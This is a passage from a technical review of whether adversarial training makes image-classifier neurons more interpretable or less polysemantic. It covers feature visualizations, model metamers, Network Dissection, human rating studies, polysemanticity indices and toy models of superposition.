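Reconstruction also can't show whether individual neurons are monosemantic. Rotating the whole layer could turn each neuron into a mixture of features, but it would not change the distances between representations, so the reconstructed images would stay the same.

### Visualizing and adding single components

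Single components of the representation do depend on the neurons' axes. Engstrom and colleagues maximised one component at a time with 200 plain gradient steps. Their L2 limit of 1,000 has no effect, because two images of this size with values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most about 388.

Optimising an image for a component of the robust network produced the same recognisable pattern whether the process began from noise or from a photograph. For two components picked at random, the test images with the highest activations also contained that component's pattern. The standard ResNet-50 gave mostly meaningless images. To be fair to standard networks, the researchers also tried a VGG16, an older architecture whose visualizations tend to look better, with jitter and random rotation. The pictures improved, but the researchers still judged them far less recognisable than those from the robust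 network. They also cite a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, whose regularised visualizations became a standard method, and who found that neurons in the same layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) did not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas.

The optimization used to visualize a component can also edit a photograph if it is stopped early. Engstrom and colleagues started from a photograph and increased one component until it exceeded all the others. Increasing one component added stripes to whatever was in the photograph, and increasing another added red limbs. No one measured how often this worked or asked people to name the added feature.

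### Generating images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, optimised images for class scores instead of single components and measured the quality of the results. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images, drew a blurry random image from it, and took 60 gradient steps towards the class within an L2 distance of 40. They used robust ResNet-50 models, with a training limit of 3 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They also varied this procedure to fill in missing parts of photographs, turn horses into zebras and convert rough sketches into realistic images.

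The generated images were evaluated with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier is confident about each image and its answers vary across the set. BigGAN and WGAN-GP are generative adversarial networks trained specifically to produce images, and BigGAN was the leading one at the time.

| Source of the images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
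| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier achieved a better Inception Score than BigGAN but a worse Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Its distance was 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks, so they may push the scoring classifier into high confidence. The Inception Score is therefore poor evidence that people would recognise the images, and the samples printed in the paper are better evidence.

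They also trained a classifier with L-infinity perturbations to tell horses from zebras. It seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and turning a zebra into a horse did not work as expected. Anyone can recognise blue sky, so even with a robust network, a picture can be readable and still show something other than what the unit's label suggests.

Later work used these gradients to generate images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model produces better images when guided by a robust classifier than by an ordinary one. *MAGIC* (2022) describes image synthesis with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a low perturbation limit so that it stays accurate. If weak adversarial training is enough to produce readable images, they need not come with the large loss of accuracy seen in strongly robust models.

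### Whether people recognise the images

Engstrom and colleagues and Santurkar and colleagues mostly left readers to judge the images, whereas Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran controlled experiments in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image built to produce nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some layer of a network. Feather and colleagues made metamers with the same reconstruction procedure, starting from white noise and running for 24,000 steps. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of random image pairs matched each other, and if the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same class.

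They built metamers for 400 photographs from 16 categories. Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons, so chance accuracy was one in sixteen. In an earlier laboratory version, people recognised nearly nine in ten natural images.

For ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from deeper layers less often, and their performance was close to chance for the last layers. The networks classified the metamers as well as they classified the photographs. People recognised deep-layer metamers significantly more often when they came from adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet (an older, shallower classifier) than from the standard versions. The effect was large in both architectures (partial η², a measure of effect size, was above 0.85), with 20 participants for each. However, participants recognised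 the late-layer metamers of every robust model less well than natural images. Feather and colleagues add that having participants choose among 16 options overstates how recognisable the metamers are, because people can beat chance on badly distorted images.

Training on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not bring the same benefit, so the perturbations need to be adversarial. Adding a smoothness regulariser when generating metamers for a standard AlexNet helped, but less than adversarial training did, so smoothness alone does not explain the advantage of robust models.

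Across 26 vision models, the more robust ones had more recognisable metamers at the final layer (a rank correlation of 0.73), but most of this correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099). If adversarial training makes images readable by reducing superposition, and greater robustness means less superposition, recognisability should keep rising with robustness. The weak correlation among adversarially trained models is a problem for the simplest version of this account, but doesn't refute it, because a sample of 25 models could miss a moderate relationship and nobody measured superposition in these models.

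Changing a network's architecture can also make its metamers easier to recognise. Feather and colleagues modified AlexNet to reduce aliasing, the distortion that arises when a network shrinks its activation maps without smoothing them first. They compared it with an AlexNet whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the anti-aliased network's metamers much more often, mainly at intermediate layers. There is no obvious reason why less aliasing should mean fewer features per dimension.

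One finding does lean towards superposition. Other networks mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, but recognised those of robust networks more often. Feather and colleagues conclude that standard networks ignore differences between images in idiosyncratic ways, and that adversarial training removes some of these idiosyncrasies. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, so networks trained on the same data should learn many of the same ones and recognise metamers built from them. Under superposition, however, which features overlap could well depend on how each network happened to arrange them. But aliasing might be just as idiosyncratic, and reducing it also made intermediate-layer metamers easier for other networks to recognise.

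### What a clean image leaves open

The images above show that robust networks respond to things people can see. Given how the method works, a clean visualization of a unit does not imply that the unit has a single meaning.

Suppose a neuron's activation is max(s, 0.8g), where s measures how strongly an image contains a dog's snout and g how strongly it contains a car's grille. The optimisation starts from noise in which both equal 0.1, so the activation is 0.1 and comes from the snout, since 0.8g is only 0.08. The gradient with respect to g is zero, so every step adds more snout, and the final picture shows a snout and no grille. But a photograph with a full-strength grille activates the neuron at 0.8, nearly as much as a full-strength snout does. If the optimisation had started with g at 0.2 and s still at 0.1, it would have produced a grille.

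The clarity of a neuron's visualization can vary separately from the number of meanings the neuron has. Adversarial training could make both pictures of a polysemantic neuron clearer without changing the neuron's formula. A neuron that responds only to one texture people can't see is monosemantic, but its visualization would look like noise.

The visualizations by Engstrom and colleagues partly guard against this mistake, because their components produced the same pattern from several starting images. Starting from an image that already contained a grille would reveal the second meaning. But a few starting images cannot cover everything a neuron might respond to.

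*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) makes the general version of this argument. A visualization finds an input where a function is highest, and sometimes another where it is lowest, but two very different functions can share both points. One example in the paper's proofs uses images with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x₂ and another outputs 1 − x₁. Both units reach their maximum of 1 at the image (0, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (1, 0), but when both pixels are 1, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The paper proves that this ambiguity remains even for functions known to be convex, or piecewise linear as ReLU networks are.

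These are worst-case results. Geirhos and colleagues accept that nobody knows how often training produces units that mislead in this way. They also cite experiments in which people used visualizations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs activated a unit more. In the same experiments, natural images helped people more than visualizations did.

They also tested visualizations of an ordinary InceptionV1. Each unit in the final layer stands for a known class, so they compared the activations caused by a unit's visualization with those caused by real photographs of its class, at every earlier layer. On a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, the visualizations scored around 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and higher after that. In the middle layers, the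 activations from a cat unit's visualization were thus about as similar to those from a photograph of a pizza as to those from a photograph of a cat. Comparisons with unusual photographs suggested that an ordinary shift in the kind of image could not explain the result.

Geirhos and colleagues ran this check on a standard network, and a robust one might do better. In a robust ResNet-50 released by Salman and colleagues, natural images and visualizations produced more similar ranges of activation than in a standard ResNet-50, and for some units a photograph gave a slightly higher activation than the visualization did. But the visualizations still did not look like photographs. A small classifier trained on images from InceptionV1 to tell the two apart was right 99.19% of the time on the robust network. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network's weights can change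 what its visualizations display while hardly changing its accuracy, including in the robust model.

Their theory gives one reason to trust robust visualizations more. If a unit's output can change by at most L for each unit of distance in the input, then every image within a distance of

$$\frac{f_{max}-f_{min}}{2L}$$

of the visualization must activate the unit more than halfway up its range. A smaller L makes this region larger, and earlier work links small L to adversarial robustness. In a robust network, the visualization should therefore represent a wider range of inputs. This argument concerns how quickly a unit's output changes and would hold even if superposition had not fallen at all.

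A smaller result points the same way. For 84 units of InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues compared how well people could interpret each unit with how much the gradient changed direction during optimisation. Units whose gradients turned less in the first steps tended to be easier to interpret (rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). A second measure of linearity, based on the whole path, showed no relation to interpretability, so they call the evidence preliminary. If the result holds up, the more linear behaviour that Etmann and colleagues conjectured for robust networks would by itself make units easier to interpret.

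Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualizations for exploring a network, always together with other evidence such as real images, but not for confirming a claim about it.

### Telling one meaning from several

Researchers can also look at the photographs that activate the unit most, but this can fail for the same reason as the visualization. In the example with the snout and the grille, every activation above 0.8 comes from a snout, so a researcher who looked only at the top few photographs would see dogs. It is better to sample photographs from the whole range of activations and check whether one description covers them all. The grilles would start to appear at 0.8.

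A second visualization can search for other meanings. After finding the snout, the researcher optimises a new image with a penalty for containing snouts. If the activation stays low, the unit probably has one meaning, though the optimiser may have missed others. If the new image shows a grille and activates the unit nearly as strongly, the unit has at least two meanings. This test should work better on robust networks, because on a standard network the optimiser can usually raise the activation with a pattern that nobody can interpret, which would make the result ambiguous.

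Editing photographs gives causal evidence. Painting out the snouts in many photographs and measuring how much of the unit's activity remains would show how much of its behaviour the proposed meaning accounts for. The experiments that added stripes by raising a component changed the component rather than the photograph. They show that stripes are enough to activate the component, but other features could also activate it.

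Even a unit that passes all of these tests is weak evidence about superposition, since a monosemantic neuron does not show how tightly the layer packs its features. Comparing neurons with random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues did on standard networks, would help distinguish alignment of features with neurons from a general cleaning of the gradients. If adversarial training aligns features with neurons, single neurons in a robust network should give clearer visualizations and narrower sets of photographs than random directions in the same layer. If random directions do just as well, cleaner gradients are enough to explain the pictures.

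## How recognisable individual neurons are in robust models

Researchers can examine one neuron at a time using visualizations and sets of photographs, but to compare whole networks they need a score that works the same way for thousands of neurons. If adversarial training makes neurons more monosemantic, robust models should score better, though they could also score better for other reasons.

### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

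The best-known score comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It relies on a collection of images with labels for the pixels that show each concept, such as a dog, a wheel, a striped texture or the colour red. The concepts fall into six types: objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. Scoring a unit, here a whole channel, takes four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation map, a coarse grid that gives its activation at each position.
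2. Find the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation is above that level. Call the marked region M(x) for image x.
4. Compare M(x) with L(x), the pixels that carry the label for a given concept.

The comparison is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images:

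$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}.$$

The intersection over union (IoU) equals 1 if a channel's strongest activations cover exactly the pixels labelled with a concept, and 0 if they don't overlap those pixels at all. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and label it with its highest-scoring concept.

That threshold is lenient. If the marked region and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels gives 77/1,923, just over 0.04. A channel can therefore count as a dog detector even when 92% of its strongest activations fall outside dogs, so the label does not mean the channel is monosemantic.

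The score also depends on how features line up with neurons. Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match concepts better than random linear combinations of units do. The extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that units in standard networks are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary basis for the same space.

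A rotation can therefore change the number of detectors without changing the features. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and another to sky. Each unit marks 1,000 pixels, each concept covers 1,000 pixels, and 150 of each unit's marked pixels fall on its concept. Both units score 150/1,850, or 0.081, and count as detectors. After the two features are rotated by 45 degrees, the first unit responds equally to dogs and sky, while sky raises the second unit's activation and dogs lower it. The first unit still marks 1,000 pixels, but 75 fall on dogs and 75 on sky. It scores 75/1,925, or 0.039, for each concept and no longer counts as a detector. The layer now has one detector instead of two, although it represents the same two features in perpendicular directions.

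### Neurons on adversarial images

A neuron that looks like a parrot detector on photographs can respond strongly to an altered photograph with no parrot in it. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, call such a neuron ambiguous. They trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet in a way meant to reduce this ambiguity, with the loss

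$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x^*, y) + \beta\, d\big(\phi(x), \phi(x^*)\big).$$

Here x* is an adversarial version of the image x, made with a single gradient step instead of the several steps of PGD. The first two terms train the model to label both images correctly. The third is the consistency loss, which penalizes the distance d between the layer's activations φ on the clean image and on the adversarial one. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms.

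They then used Network Dissection to find the share of neurons that align with a concept, first on real images and then on adversarial ones. The totals below sum their figures for the six concept types. "Robust" means their models trained adversarially with the consistency loss.

| Network | Texture, real images | Object, real images | All types, real images | All types, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
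| AlexNet, standard | 13.3% | 17.2% | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| AlexNet, robust | 20.7% | 16.4% | 42.2% | 35.2% |
| VGG-16, standard | 11.9% | 34.6% | 62.4% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16, robust | 18.0% | 30.9% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 12.7% | 33.8% | 57.5% | 12.2% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 21.3% | 33.8% | 69.8% | 26.7% |

On real images, the robust models have more aligned neurons, but mostly because they have more texture detectors. Excluding texture detectors, the share of aligned neurons is about 4 points lower in the robust models than in the standard ones for AlexNet and VGG-16, and about 4 points higher for ResNet-18.

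The larger gains are on adversarial images, especially for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. This is roughly what the consistency loss should produce, because it trains the network to keep its activations stable when an attacker alters the image. A neuron that matched a concept before the attack is then more likely to match it afterwards. Dong and colleagues compared standard models only with models that had both adversarial training and the consistency loss, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Their models were also only mildly robust. The robust ResNet-18 classified 27.56% of images correctly under a single-step attack, compared with 4.41% for the standard version, and lost about 12 points of accuracy on clean images.

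Neurons in standardly trained models could stop matching their concepts under attack because of interference, but also because they respond to non-robust features that an attacker can add to any image.

Dong and colleagues also proposed a measure closer to monosemanticity. For each neuron, they take the probability $p_i$ that an image that activates it belongs to class i. Let $a_{ij}$ be the similarity of two classes, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the classes get further apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. The neuron's consistency is

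$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\, a_{ij}\, p_j.$$

If a neuron responds equally often to two classes, it scores 0.5 + 0.5a, where a is the similarity between the classes. The score is close to 1 for two breeds of cat and close to 0.5 for a cat and a truck.

Averaged over the last convolutional layer, consistency on images in general was slightly lower in all three robust models, falling from 0.0261 to 0.0251 in ResNet-18. On adversarial images it rose, from 0.0133 to 0.0206 in the same network. By the paper's own measure, then, the neurons became harder to fool but not more consistent overall.

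### Detecting simpler things

The extra texture detectors are part of a wider pattern. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with versions they trained adversarially, using an L2 perturbation limit of 3 and seven PGD steps. They ran Network Dissection on every channel in each network's main convolutional layers, from 1,152 channels in AlexNet to 5,808 in GoogLeNet.

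The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 117% more colour detectors and 7% more texture detectors than its standard counterpart, but 28% fewer object detectors. The changes were often largest in the later layers, where standard networks have most of their object detectors.

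The objects that robust channels still detected were simpler. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer channels for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Sky varies less between photographs than dogs, which differ in breed, pose and size. A channel that switches from detecting dogs to detecting sky could become a better detector with a clearer visualization, even if its layer represents as many features as before and packs them just as tightly.

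One of Chen and colleagues' results does look like a fall in polysemanticity. They counted the concepts each channel matched with an IoU of at least 0.01. The average fell 14%, from 26.07 in the standard AlexNet to 22.43 in the robust one, and ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. They infer that a robust network needs more neurons to do the same work, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that wider networks did better.

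But the labels overlap, so a channel that matches 22 concepts does not have 22 separate meanings. A channel that responds to dogs' heads could also score for dogs, cats, heads, muzzles and fur. A channel that responds to a plain blue area would match fewer labels because fewer labels describe such an area. A network's channels could therefore match fewer labels just because they detect simpler things. Separating this effect from a real drop in meanings per channel would require comparing only channels that detect the same concept in both networks, such as the striped-texture channels.

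The first layer shows a similar simplification. Chen and colleagues measured the total variation of the filters' weights, where a lower value means a smoother filter. They also tested whether the networks rely on shape or texture, using images that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Among the images that a network assigned to either the shape's class or the texture's class, they counted how often it chose the shape.

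| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape chosen, standard | 26.39% | 25.08% | 22.20% |
| Shape chosen, robust | 65.32% | 65.56% | 70.36% |
| Mean total variation of filters, standard | 110.20 | 36.53 | 18.35 |
| Mean total variation of filters, robust | 63.59 | 22.79 | 19.96 |

Adversarial training made the filters much smoother in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50, it made the first-layer filters smoother but the filters as a whole slightly rougher on average, so Chen and colleagues' description of robust filters as smoother on average doesn't hold for that network. To test what smooth filters do in AlexNet, they added random noise to the images. The noise made the first-layer activation maps rougher in the standard network and hardly changed them in the robust one. The robust filters also looked less varied, with many black-and-white edge detectors where the standard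 network had coloured ones. A network that had dropped some features would look like this whether or not its remaining features overlapped less.

The shape results seem to conflict with the detector counts, because the robust networks have more texture detectors and yet rely more on shape. To investigate, Chen and colleagues switched off one channel at a time and counted the images that the network then classified differently. Switching off a texture channel in the standard AlexNet affected almost twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones, while in the robust AlexNet it affected both about equally. One channel in the standard network, labelled "spiralled" (IoU 0.057), responds to circular patterns including car wheels and clocks. Switching it off changed 18 shape-based answers and 22 texture-based ones. A channel's Network Dissection label is therefore weak evidence of how the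 rest of the network uses it.

The shift towards simple detectors can occur without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 trained by other researchers only on images with scrambled textures. It classified by shape rather than texture 81.37% of the time, and like the robust model it had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the standard network. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it classified by texture 79.7% of the time and had more object detectors again. The kinds of concept a network's neurons detect therefore depend heavily on its training images, and can change without any pressure against interference.

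### Whether people can predict a neuron's response

Human raters can recognise patterns that Network Dissection misses because no one has labelled them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruited online workers to judge units from nine ImageNet models, including a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

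In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Two photographs appeared in the middle, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The reference images were ImageNet photographs in one condition and feature visualizations in the other. The researchers sampled 84 units from each model, and 30 people judged each unit in each condition.

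Researchers had tuned the usual visualization settings for GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues set the strength of a diversity term separately for each unit to make the visualizations comparable across models. This term makes the images in a set differ from one another, so that they show several meanings if the unit has them. The team used the highest strength at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They left out visualizations for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method for making them.

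With visualizations as references, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and better than on every other model tested except GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. Photographs helped far more than visualizations for every model, including the robust one.

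Adversarial training clearly made visualizations better references, but there was little sign that it did the same for photographs. This suggests that it mainly improved the visualizations. If robust neurons responded to fewer things, photographs should have become better references too, since nine photographs with one theme are easier to match than nine that mix two. The test may have missed a small change in the neurons, because the researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points.

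The photographs may also have concealed second meanings of a unit, because both the references and the test images came from the extremes of its activation. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the test images from the 99th percentile instead, performance fell sharply, and with visualizations it dropped almost to chance. They tried this on a standard ResNet-50 and on one trained on 400 million images, but not on the robust model. Running the harder version on that model would better test whether its neurons are more monosemantic.

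Zimmermann and colleagues thought larger models might be easier to interpret, partly because they have room to give each feature its own unit. They found no such trend with size, and the newer ConvNeXt and ViT models did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model tested. Larger networks may use the extra room for more features, or the score may not be sensitive to superposition. Zimmermann and colleagues note that their method assumes features line up with individual units. People performed better than chance, which gives that assumption some support but does not rule out features spread across many units.

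Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) estimate that having people score all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about 25,000 dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they replaced the raters with an automated score that correlates well with human results. According to the Brendel Group's project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score reproduces the ranking of models in the 2023 human data, which include the robust ResNet-50. An automated score could make the comparison feasible for every unit in a whole family of robust models, such as the one Salman and colleagues released. But because the score is validated by its agreement with people, it shares the limitations of the human data, including the assumption that features line up with units.

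### Scoring polysemanticity

None of these scores directly measures whether a neuron has several unrelated meanings. Some newer measures are designed to, usually by collecting the images that activate a neuron most and checking whether they fall into distinct groups.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take a neuron's top images (about 30 in their ImageNet experiments) and crop each to the part that matters for the neuron. They pass the crops through a model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give similar vectors to images with similar meanings. The neuron's clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the n resulting vectors:

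$$I_{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

For polysemanticity, they split the vectors into two clusters and add up each cluster to get two sums, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Their formula then reduces to

$$I_{poly} = 1 - \cos(s_1, s_2).$$

The method splits a neuron's top images into two clusters and calculates polysemanticity as one minus the cosine similarity between the clusters' sums. If half the images show snouts and half show grilles, the similarity might be 0.3, giving a polysemanticity of 0.7. If all the images show snouts, the similarity might be 0.95, giving 0.05. In user studies with more than 200 participants, the computed measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements.

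This measure has two weaknesses for comparing robust and standard models. It uses only the strongest activations, so it could miss a second meaning that activates the neuron more weakly. It also groups images by what they depict. A neuron that responds only to blue might have a car, a bird and a swimming pool among its top images, and it would look polysemantic if the cropping left enough of each object to identify it. Chen and colleagues found many more colour detectors in robust networks, so adversarial training could raise this score without giving any neuron a second meaning.

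Dreyer and colleagues left adversarial training for future work, but they tested other changes to training. In a VGG-13, dropout made neurons clearer but also more redundant, meaning that more of them had similar top images. Marshall and Kirchner's coding argument predicts redundancy under dropout, but it also suggests that neurons should become more mixed. A network can apparently gain some tolerance to noise by making near-copies of a neuron, each with one clear meaning. The effect was weak in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, so it may depend on the architecture.

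Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combine three measurements of a neuron's 50 most activating image patches. They turn the patches into vectors with CLIP and sort them into between two and five clusters. S measures how well separated the clusters are, and Q how closely they match the images' class labels. D is the gap between a cluster's best and second-best matching text description, averaged over the clusters, so it is high when each cluster has one obvious name. They compare each raw value X with the mean μ and standard deviation s of the values they get from randomised data, and multiply the results:

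$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}, \qquad \hat{X} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu)/s}}.$$

A neuron at chance level on all three scores 0.5³ = 0.125, and the maximum is 1. Gupta and Kumar applied the index to a single standard ResNet-50, where the last block of layers scored higher than the one before it. They did not test a robust model.

The index would be hard to interpret on a robust model. A neuron scores higher when its clusters are tidy and easy to name, so if adversarial training made both meanings of a two-meaning neuron more recognisable, the neuron would look more polysemantic. The rankings are also unstable. With 40 patches instead of 50, the ranking correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and switching to another text encoder gave D scores with a correlation of about 0.21.

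The randomised comparison for S also looks wrong. Gupta and Kumar rotate all the vectors at random to measure how much clustering would appear by chance. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so the rotated vectors form the same clusters as the originals. Ŝ should therefore be near 0.5 for every neuron, apart from small differences in how the clustering algorithm starts. But they report that Ŝ perfectly separates real neurons in the last block from the randomised ones, so they may have run a different procedure from the one they describe.

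A third approach does not use an outside model such as CLIP. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, represents each input to a neuron as a list of the incoming values, each multiplied by the neuron's weight for it. The sum of the list largely determines the neuron's activation, so the list shows which incoming values caused it. Foote groups inputs with similar lists and uses the number of groups, or the distances between them, as a measure of polysemanticity. If a neuron responded to blue in the same way in a car and in a bird, both inputs would fall into one group, regardless of how similar CLIP rated the pictures.

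Foote also samples inputs that reach at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation instead of only the strongest, which would include a second meaning that activates the neuron at 80% strength. The experiments cover the language model GPT-2 small and a small network for handwritten digits. The method needs only a network's weights and activations, so researchers could apply it to matched standard and robust classifiers, but it would not distinguish polysemanticity caused by superposition from the other kinds.

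## Small networks whose features are known

Neuron scores cannot show whether superposition fell. In a small network trained on synthetic data, researchers choose the features, so they can count how many the network represents and measure how much they overlap. The numbers should not be expected to carry over to a ResNet trained on photographs, but small networks may still help predict whether adversarial training reduces superposition in a classifier, and what else should change if it does.

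### The model and the measure

Elhage and colleagues set up the model that later work uses. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

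Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. Column i of W, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature i, and the network reads the feature back along the same direction. The vector b holds one bias per feature, and a negative bias discards weak readings. The model has no images or classes. It represents one layer that must pass on more features than it has dimensions.

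Representing an extra feature lowers the loss because the network can recover it, but raises the loss through interference with other features. In a linear network, the benefit never outweighs the interference. A ReLU makes the extra feature worthwhile by setting negative values to zero, which lets two features share one dimension if they point in opposite directions (an antipodal pair). When only one is active, the other's value is negative and the ReLU removes the error. Interference remains only when both are active, which happens in 1% of inputs at 90% sparsity. Elhage and colleagues point out that many visual features seem to be sparse, since most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head. If so, an ordinary image classifier should use a lot of superposition.

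A feature that the network represents has a column of length about 1, and one that it ignores has a column of length about 0. The sum of all the squared weights is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing by the number of hidden dimensions gives the features per dimension:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}.$$

More than one feature per hidden dimension means superposition. When Elhage and colleagues raised the sparsity in a network with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, the number of features per dimension stayed near 1 over a range of sparsities, and then near 2 over another, where the features were arranged in antipodal pairs.

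Papers define n differently. Gorton and Lewis define n as the number of features, 100, and print the formula with n in the denominator. A network that represented all 100 features would then score only 1. But they treat values above 1 as the sign of superposition, so the divisor must be their 20 hidden dimensions. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, also divides by n, but uses n for the hidden dimensions and m for the features.

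The measure depends on the lengths of the columns, not the angles between them. Five unit vectors in two dimensions score 2.5 whether they are evenly spaced or bunched together. The score can therefore fall only if the network drops some features or shortens their columns.

### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon arrangement, without the bias and the ReLU, the reading of the first feature is

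$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.31x_2 - 0.81x_3 - 0.81x_4 + 0.31x_5.$$

An attacker who can change the input by an L2 length of ε does the most damage to this reading by changing each feature in proportion to its coefficient. The reading then moves by ε times the length of the list of coefficients:

$$\sqrt{1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2} = \sqrt{5/2} \approx 1.58.$$

Without superposition, the other four coefficients are zero and the reading moves by ε. With superposition and ε = 0.1, the best attack adds 0.063 to the first feature and 0.020 to each of its neighbours, and subtracts 0.051 from each of the other two. The reading rises by 0.158, and 0.095 of that comes from the four features that should not affect it.

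For n unit vectors spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor is √(n/m), the square root of the features per dimension. It is 1.41 for antipodal pairs and 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. This linear calculation ignores the bias and the ReLU, so it overstates the damage on sparse inputs. If a reading is well below zero, the ReLU still outputs zero after an attacker shifts it slightly.

The example implies that an attack on an image classifier should slightly change many features, including ones unrelated to the object. If every overlap halved, the interference part of the gradient's squared length would fall to a quarter.

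### Vulnerability rises with superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested the link by attacking networks trained at different sparsities, limiting each perturbation to 10% of the average input length. Gradient-based attacks worked badly for very sparse features because the output ReLUs were zero 99% of the time and passed back no gradient, so the team instead calculated the best linear attack on each feature, as in the pentagon, and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The team adds that more training data might not reduce vulnerability, since the best network for sparse features would use superposition even with unlimited data.

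Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was active, from always to one input in ten. With the same kind of attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Their main experiments used a different attack, which added a little noise to the input to avoid the zero gradients and then took a single gradient step. Vulnerability to this attack still rose overall with features per dimension, but it dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs.

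They do not explain the dip, though they conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. One possible reason is that each feature in an antipodal pair overlaps with only one other. An attacker who raises one feature and lowers the other increases the first reading and pushes the second below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero and so hides the error.

These experiments varied superposition by varying sparsity, which also changes the inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through. Their adversarially trained networks are a further check, because the amount of superposition in them changes while the data stay the same.

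### What adversarial training changes

Elhage and colleagues tried adversarial training only briefly. To save computation, they attacked one random feature at a time with the calculated attack. Superposition fell, but removing it entirely took attacks 80% as long as the input. They found this unsatisfying and suggested that stronger attacks might work better.

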